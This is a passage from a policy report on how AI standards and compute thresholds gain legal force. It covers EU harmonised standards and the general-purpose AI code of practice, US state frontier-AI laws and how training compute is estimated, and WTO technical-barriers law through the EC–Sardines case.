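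*James Elliott* also limits the effect of a presumption. The court held that the presumption served the free movement of goods and did not settle whether the rock was of merchantable quality under the contract of sale. By the same reasoning, a hiring company that buys faulty software could probably still sue a vendor that had followed EN 18286, so the standard helps a provider less against its customers than against regulators.

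*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to standards, which people often have to pay to read because standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling copies. Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, on toys and on the release of nickel from objects that touch the skin, and the Commission refused. The court annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It reasoned that anyone challenging a presumption has to show that a product fails the standard or that the standard is deficient, which they can hardly do without reading it.

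The Commission accepts that the ruling requires it to disclose cited standards, but argues that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law and stay confidential. On that reading, the public can see a standard while there is still time to influence it only during the enquiry period. The Commission's position is legally defensible, but it fits poorly with the court's reasoning, because many of the choices that affect people's rights are made during drafting.

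### The Code of Practice as a second route

None of this yet applies to the most capable models as such. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and a code of practice is used in place of standards for them. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

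Independent experts drafted the code with companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of those models must write a safety framework, define levels of risk they will not accept, evaluate each model, protect its weights and report serious incidents. These duties resemble the Seoul pledges, except that a regulator receives the documents.

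About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, but companies that refuse the code must still comply with the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

Signing the code mainly simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. A signatory can point to the code to show how it complies, and the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep to it. A company that hasn't signed has to explain and defend its own method, and should expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. The Commission presents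 the code as comparable to harmonised standards for practical purposes. That comparison is fair for daily compliance but would matter less in a contested case.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

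The code is therefore currently the more important of the two European instruments for frontier developers. It is also quicker to write; drafting took less than a year. Its drawback is that the Commission has to judge a developer's compliance largely case by case, without an agreed test.

### American routes

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a government's "power of the pen", meaning statutes and regulations, from its "power of the purse", meaning purchasing, taxes and grants. General laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection apply to AI, so the paper's October 2025 finding that no federal law or regulation applied to AI systems such as large language models goes too far. But no federal statute is comparable to the AI Act. A standard can still gain force in several ways.

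A legislature or agency can make a private standard binding by naming it in a law or rule, a method called incorporation by reference. Most American states and cities regulate electrical wiring this way, by adopting the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. Federal agencies have to specify an edition, so a revised standard does not bind anyone until the agency adopts the new version. This makes the method a poor fit for AI, where a test can be obsolete in a year.

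Colorado's 2024 AI act takes a more flexible approach. It requires developers and deployers (companies that put a system to use) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Under the act as passed, a deployer's risk management is assessed partly against either the latest version of a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or ISO/IEC 42001. A company that finds and fixes its own violation can also use compliance with such a framework as a defence. Colorado's legislators thus accepted ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission had rejected for Article 17. Because the act refers to the latest version of the NIST framework, an outside body can change what the law means without a vote by the legislature. The state later postponed the act and set up a task force to revise it, so the act is more useful as an example of how to draft such a reference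 than of how to enforce one.

Public.Resource.Org, one of the groups that won the EU case, also posted American standards online after governments had incorporated them into law. A US federal appeals court held in 2023 that this was fair use under copyright law.

A government can make a standard a condition of its contracts without passing a law. The US Department of Defense requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's security guidelines, which are otherwise voluntary. A contractor that falsely claims to comply may have to pay triple damages under the False Claims Act. Similarly, an agency could require AI suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or pass a specified evaluation. The requirement binds only companies that want the contract, and a new administration can drop it from future contracts.

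**Negligence.** A person injured by an AI system can sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care, and a court may treat a published standard as evidence of what careful companies do. Falling short of the standard hurts a company's case more than complying helps it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Complying with a weak standard therefore may not protect an AI developer. This route only works after someone has been harmed and can prove the cause, so it does little about catastrophic risks.

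New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer has to publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can use a tool with a very low ratio without violating this law.

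States are now extending audits from hiring tools to AI safety. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and California created a registry of AI auditors in 2026. A registry helps identify competent auditors, but they also need something to measure a developer against. If that is only the developer's own safety framework, the audit can show whether the company kept its promises but not whether those promises were adequate. Naming an outside standard in the law would fix this, provided the standard contained real tests.

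### Late standards and postponed duties

The European route depends on committees finishing on time, and they missed both the first deadline of April 2025 and the second in August 2025. Reaching consensus among many countries and interests is slow, and JTC 21 was writing several standards at once on subjects that no earlier law had covered. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the Commission found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the standards' structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

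In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted an emergency procedure that allowed a draft with a positive enquiry result to skip the formal vote, with comments from the enquiry held over for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A smaller group was also to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that these measures could undermine consensus. The objection is serious because a private committee's right to write rules rests largely on its claim to represent a consensus. Despite the new procedure, EN 18286 went to a formal vote.

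The legislature then passed Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). According to the preamble, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected partly because of delays in finalising standards and setting up national authorities (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The postponement was also part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

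The episode shows that relying on standards can weaken a law as well as strengthen it. Companies that wanted more time could reasonably argue that nobody should have to comply before the standards existed, and they didn't have to defeat the AI Act in Parliament to do so. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with later dates as a backstop. The legislature set fixed dates instead, which made the law less dependent on the standards committees' progress.

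The main European drafts stand as follows:

| Draft or standard | Subject | AI Act article | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; datasets | 10 | In development in July 2026 |
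| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development in July 2026 |

The enquiry dates come from the title page of CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the catalogue entry for its draft *prEN 18282*. The European Parliament's timeline confirms that only EN 18286 had completed the process by October.

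EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the risk management and cybersecurity standards would be ready in about April 2027, some seven months before the high-risk duties begin in December. Any draft that enters enquiry after about 18 December 2026 would miss that deadline. This forecast relies on a single case, and later drafts may move faster now that the Commission and the committee have completed the process once. Still, providers need months to adapt a product after a standard appears, so there is little time to spare. Warning signs would be drafts that have not reached enquiry by early 2027, the Commission refusing to cite a finished standard, or calls for a second postponement.

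### Who writes the rules

Large companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, and the rules they help write will apply to their own products. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It asked for disclosure of the experts' affiliations and the consultants' clients, and for minutes and working documents to be public.

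The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21's working groups, according to a survey launched in March 2025. It also defended the industry's role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It argued that a conflict-of-interest rule like the one for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers altogether.

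The survey does not settle the matter. Outsiders cannot check its result, because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also gives a part-time academic the same weight as a company's full-time standards team. But the evidence of capture is mostly about who attends. To prove capture, critics would have to show that a requirement was weakened because a company wanted it to be, and confidentiality makes that almost impossible to confirm or rule out.

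The EU also funds organisations representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment to take part in standard-setting, and the small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. Their budgets are modest. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all European standards, not just those on AI. The Commission concedes that long procedures and the cost of taking part remain obstacles for these organisations.

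On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to make the standards bodies it relies on more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply. Publishing participants' affiliations would be an easy first step and would let outsiders test the Commission's claim about who takes part.

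### Testing paperwork instead of models

A standard can be finished on time and fairly drafted and still measure the wrong thing. In its own checklist, the Commission prefers requirements about a product's design and properties to requirements about a company's competence or resources. Yet the first AI standard to gain legal force, EN 18286, is about the company, because Article 17 regulates the provider's management. The standard is more demanding than an ordinary quality system; as adamleonsmith puts it, quality here means compliance with the whole Act. But for now the only finished standard under the Act covers procedures, while those for data, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity remain drafts.

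Process standards are popular for good reasons. They apply to every kind of AI system, they last longer than a benchmark that next year's models will saturate, and committees find it easier to agree that a company must set a limit than to agree on the limit. A company that keeps proper records is also easier to investigate after an accident. The danger is that a regulator, a buyer or a court treats a certificate of compliance as proof that the system is safe.

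Outsiders can look for this failure in the audit reports. If the reports list policies, meetings and signatures but no test results, or if auditors never find a system that has to change before release, the standard probably binds companies to little more than producing documents. A stronger sign would be a provider that passes its audit and then sells a system that fails an independent test of the risk it claimed to manage. In Europe, such a provider could still be presumed to conform with Article 17.

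## Setting a compute threshold that several legislatures can share

A legislature can copy a number from another government's rules without negotiating anything, and compute thresholds have spread this way since 2023. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure from a US executive order that has since been revoked. Copying creates no obligation between governments, so any of them can change the number or drop it.

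A compute threshold is narrower than a standard because it determines only which models a law covers. The legislature still has to decide what the developers of those models must do.

### How to estimate training compute

Besides counting chips and running time, a developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. The usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

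Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a little shorter than an average English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It takes two operations to multiply the parameter by an incoming value and add the result to a running total, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

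Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only about a third of California's 10²⁶. With the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. Meta reported a similar figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier could just about train a model of this size in 100 days.

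The formula needs more care with models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives about 6 × 10²⁵, well above it. The lower figure is correct because idle parameters take almost no computation, but a statute that gives only a number doesn't specify which parameters to count.

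### The thresholds compared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The table's entries for California and Illinois follow the text of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The New York entry follows the summary of the state's final law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

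| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | None in the order itself | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ for systemic risk; 10²³ in guidelines for any general-purpose model | Above 10²³: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Above 10²⁵: also assess and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025 |
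| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | All developers: transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days. Revenue above $500 million: also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Close to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file ownership details | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
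| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Close to New York's, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10²⁶, plus conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is | Assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents, report to the science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

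South Korea's decree, New York's final text and the Illinois act all came in 2026, the latter two in March and July. Japan's 2025 AI law, however, has no compute threshold, and China mostly regulates the services that companies offer to the public. US export rules also limit certain data centres, but the limits are set in total processing performance (TPP) instead of FLOP.

The lower European figure shows how easily a threshold can change when no legislature has to vote on it. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model in words, and in a 2025 working paper the Commission proposed interpreting that definition with a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick. The final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP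 that July. To count as general-purpose, a model above the threshold must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The new figure corresponds to a model with about one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025). By the formula, that would be about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

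### How 10²⁶ spread

State legislatures kept using the American figure of 10²⁶ FLOP after the revocation of the executive order and the veto of the first state bill to use it. That bill, California's SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act with the same two tests in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). California then enacted SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold, dropped the cost test, and added a revenue test for the heavier duties.

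New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments met her objections by aligning it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amending act repealed and replaced the original article. Illinois also modeled its law on California's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

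The wording confirms that the legislatures copied. All three state laws use the executive order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". They also define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three legislatures are very unlikely to have chosen these casualty and damage figures independently, though two might have settled on a round number like 10²⁶ that way.

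South Korea's choice is harder to trace. Its officials could have used either the European or the American figure, and they chose the American one, which covers fewer companies. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act about six weeks after the US executive order, but they set their figure at a tenth of the American one.

Copying makes the rules more uniform but adds little evidence that 10²⁶ is the right number. Many of the same people were also involved each time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the Secure AI Project among the bill's sponsors and Anthropic among its supporters. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* names both among those whose recommendations and requests went into the Illinois amendments. This is an ordinary way to make state law and may have improved the drafting, but the four adoptions were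 not independent judgements about where the danger starts.

A high threshold is also easier to copy because it affects so few firms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for such agreements, found that they generally set lower thresholds. The proposed figures range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so the strictest is 100,000 times lower than the threshold the states share. Legislatures have agreed on a threshold that excludes nearly all developers, but they might not agree on one that included many.

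The drafts also became weaker. According to California's committee analysis, the sponsors of SB 53 removed independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. New York then cut its own penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, which brought them closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. Illinois, however, made its law stricter than California's by restoring the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference between the Illinois law and the other two.

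Three of the four adoptions are in US states, so a single act of Congress could override all three, either by making the same threshold national or by removing it. Pozza and colleagues point out that New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's campaign for a federal law instead of a patchwork of state ones. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

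### Whether the same number brings the same duties

The three state laws are similar, but the compute threshold has a different legal role in the American, Korean and European systems. The state laws define a frontier model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, however capable it is. In South Korea, a system must also meet conditions on its technology and risk. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A provider can contest that presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

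The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model therefore has no duties under the state thresholds or the Korean one. In Europe, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, with an estimate of the compute and the method used to calculate it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It would also have to evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks.

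A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. Because the laboratory has no revenue, the states would not require it to publish a safety framework, and Illinois would not require an audit. It would still have to publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents.

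The penalty clauses in California's and Illinois's laws apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million, and Pozza and colleagues describe New York's penalties in the same terms. A smaller laboratory must by law report an incident but faces no civil penalty under these clauses if it doesn't, though other laws might still apply. The revenue test spares small companies, as the drafters intended, but an AI start-up's revenue in the previous year is a poor guide to its resources.

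Incident reporting deadlines differ too, even among the copied laws. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company active in all three states will probably follow the 72-hour rule everywhere because one procedure is simpler to run, and would then meet the shorter deadline in California without any change to Californian law.

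### Why a fixed number goes out of date

A fixed threshold covers more models over time because developers use more compute, so a law that at first applies to a few leading laboratories could soon cover many ordinary products. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2025 projection that some models in 2026 would take roughly 100 times as much compute to train as was typical in 2023.

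Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 10²⁵ FLOP after a little over two years, and the law would not cover the new model. The estimate is quite uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the gains appear only at large scale and that progress for small models has been much slower. If that is right, small developers will be able to train dangerous models below the threshold later than the average suggests.

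These trends would call for opposite corrections. A threshold meant to track the frontier should rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to catch models that can do a certain amount of damage should fall as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 has both purposes. In its findings, the legislature mentions the need to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but also warns that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future. Legislators need to decide which purpose matters more before they can choose the right update.

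Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve a trained model, having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. xAI indicated in July 2025 that this stage of training Grok 4 took about as much compute as the initial training on text. The states count reinforcement learning, but it makes the total harder to estimate. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while learning from it takes about six, and developers discard many attempts. The laws don't specify whether the discarded ones count.

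More training compute also does not always make a model more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model, because it put more effort into post-training.

Inference is the computation a model uses when it answers, and models often do better on hard problems when they work for longer. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so our 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and 1,000 times as much if a user lets it reason for a million tokens. Inference doesn't change the model's training total. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether thresholds should include inference. Including it would be awkward because the developer cannot know before release how long customers will run the model.

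In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of such output takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the state threshold, even though the small model may inherit much of the larger model's skill. Under the EU guidelines, the larger model's compute counts toward whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. New York's first text covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The final version adopted California's definition, which does not mention distillation, so aligning the two states' laws created a gap.

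Spreading a training run across several data centres makes it harder for outsiders to detect, but it doesn't change the legal total, because the statutes count operations. Splitting the work between companies is more troublesome. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an unrelated company buys it and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of further training. California's definition of a frontier model seems to add the two together, which puts the model above the 10²⁶ threshold. But its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and neither company has used more than 10²⁶.

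In the EU, the original developer would be responsible in the same case, whereas in California perhaps nobody is. The developer is already far above 10²⁵ and has the full duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The buyer here has used 22%.

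### Ways to keep a threshold current

Legislators can give a regulator the power to change the threshold. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold has missed.

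American legislators have been less willing to delegate. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final version instead requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Illinois's emergency management agency will make recommendations starting in 2029, and New York's new AI office must report starting in 2028. New York's office can also write regulations to implement the law, but its power to add reporting requirements is narrower than a power to redefine a frontier model.

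Advice is slower than delegation, but it is defensible because moving the threshold decides which companies bear the costs of regulation, and elected legislators can answer for that choice. However, researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which no legislature could do. Even a regulator would struggle to keep that pace, and developers could hardly plan a long training run if the threshold might change before the run finished.

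Frequent updates also make a threshold harder to share. The four adopters of 10²⁶ match because none has revised it. If California moves to another figure in 2027 and the others wait for their own reports, the four will no longer share a threshold. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the department to take account of similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and to align with a federal definition where that fits SB 53's purposes. Illinois's reporting clause has no such requirement. An early sign of trouble would be each adopter choosing a new number for local reasons without explaining why it differs from its neighbours'.

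A capability test would address the danger more directly. Regulators could, for instance, apply duties to any model that gives real help with a biological weapon, however little compute it took. But the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote a caution from the UK's AI Security Institute that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is easier than helping a novice build a weapon.

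Under SB 53, the department should favor definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets both criteria far better than capability does. A sensible compromise is to use compute as a first filter, test only the models above the threshold, and let regulators add others when there is specific evidence against them. The EU's system is already close to this, but the state laws have the filter without the power to add models.

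Revenue is the easiest supplementary test to verify, but it mainly measures which developers can afford to comply. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. He then signed SB 53, which keeps the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test that leaves smaller developers with lighter duties. The two decisions are not necessarily inconsistent, since SB 53 is much less demanding than SB 1047, but the revenue test does not address the risk he described.

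### What an international standard could supply

An international standard would be a poor place to set the number itself. ISO standards usually take about three years to go from proposal to publication. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than twentyfold in that time. The number is also a political choice about who should carry the burden, so a legislature should set it.

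A method of counting would last longer and is much closer to what standards committees normally do. Countries can have different speed limits and still agree on how to measure speed. A counting standard would need to settle:

- whether to count all parameters or only the active ones;
- how to treat failed runs, synthetic training data and discarded attempts in reinforcement learning;
- when a distilled model inherits the compute of the larger one;
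- how to add up training by different companies, and which of them is responsible for the total;
- how accurate an estimate must be, and which records a developer should keep to support it.

Such a method would let a developer calculate one total for each model and compare it with every threshold, even if the EU stayed at 10²⁵ and the states at 10²⁶. Legislatures could adopt the method by reference and update their thresholds without reopening the definitions, which would make revisions quicker and easier for others to follow. A standard could also describe how to run capability tests, though agreement on those will probably take longer because the science is less settled.

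Companies might resist a rule that raises their totals, and the committees' usual compromises could leave the difficult cases vague. Checking the totals is a more basic problem. The transparency reports that California and Illinois require cover a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission of their estimates, but the public may never see them. Unless the states ask for the figure too, a company could count in its own favour, conclude that its model falls just below 10²⁶ and publish nothing, and its regulators might not learn that the count was open to dispute.

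## Carrying standards across borders through trade law and market access

The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to use international standards in some of their product rules, including standards written after they joined. A government can therefore acquire a duty to use a new standard without signing a new treaty. If ISO published a method for counting training compute, for example, no legislature would have to adopt it, but WTO members might have to use it in some product rules. Companies also have to follow a large market's rules to sell there, and they may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere.

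### How a trade treaty gives force to later standards

The promise appears in the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT agreement), which took effect in 1995. It replaced a 1979 code that had only 32 signatories, according to *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a course from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The text of that code, the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, already contained much the same duty.

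The agreement applies to technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or the way producers make it. Two of its articles make international standards matter:

- Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards "as a basis for" its rules, if such standards exist or are nearly complete. It may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective. The article gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples of reasons.
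- Under Article 2.5, a government must explain its rule if another member asks. If the rule pursues one of the objectives that the agreement lists, such as safety or national security, and follows the international standard, WTO tribunals presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. A complainant can try to rebut the presumption.

The standard remains voluntary for companies, and governments owe the duty only to one another. A manufacturer that objects to a foreign rule has to persuade its own government to bring a case.

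### EC–Sardines: a voluntary standard decides a case

The leading case on Article 2.4 is about canned fish. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, writes voluntary international food standards. Its 1978 standard on canned sardines covers 21 species and reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly around Europe's coasts. Sellers may call the other 20 "X sardines", where X is a country, a region, the species or its common name.

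A stricter 1989 European regulation allowed only *Sardina pilchardus* to be sold as sardines. Peru cans a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*, and could not sell it in Europe even as "Peruvian sardines". Peru took the European Communities, the EU's forerunner at the WTO, to a dispute panel in 2001 and won. The Europeans appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, whose report is *European Communities* (2002).

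The Europeans argued that Article 2.4 could not apply to a regulation adopted before the agreement existed. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that the duty is continuing and covers rules already in force. It endorsed the panel's reasoning that governments could otherwise escape any international standard by legislating first. The ruling matters for AI because the EU and several other legislatures wrote their laws before most of the relevant international standards were ready.

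The Europeans also claimed that only standards adopted by consensus count. The Appellate Body pointed out that ISO and IEC's own definition of a standard requires consensus and that the treaty's negotiators had left the word out, which it took to be deliberate. On this reading, a government could have to use a standard that its own national body voted against. (The record didn't show that the Codex standard had lacked consensus anyway.)

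The parties next disputed what it means to use a standard "as a basis" for a rule. The Europeans proposed a "rational relationship" between the two, which would have been easy to satisfy. The Appellate Body required a very strong and close relationship, and held that at a minimum the standard and the rule must not contradict each other. A government also has to use all the parts of a standard that bear on its rule, so the Europeans could not rely on the clause that reserved the plain name for their fish while ignoring the next clause, which let Peru use a qualified name.

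Europe did win one important point on appeal. The panel had required it to prove that the Codex standard was unsuitable, but the Appellate Body ruled that the complaining country must prove the standard is both effective, meaning capable of achieving the regulator's objectives, and appropriate, meaning suited to them. Peru met this burden because Europe's objectives of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition all depended on the claim that European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean one species. The panel had found that the evidence did not establish this for most member states.

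The Europeans had until 1 July 2003 to comply, after one extension. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1181/2003* (2003) took effect that day and let sellers use "sardines" for the other 20 species, provided they added the scientific name. It rejected purely geographic names as not distinctive enough, so Peru's exporters could write "sardines *Sardinops sagax*" but not simply "Peruvian sardines". Peru accepted this, and the US Trade Representative's *Trade Description of Sardines* records that the two sides notified a settlement on 25 July. The voluntary standard had forced a large economy to change its law, though the Europeans still chose the wording.

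### US–Tuna II: who can write an international standard

A decade later Mexico tried to use the same article against the United States. Some fleets catch tuna by chasing the dolphins that swim above them and surrounding both with a net. US rules denied a "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way in the eastern tropical Pacific. Mexico wanted the United States to use the definition from a regional dolphin conservation agreement, which would have allowed the label on some of that tuna.

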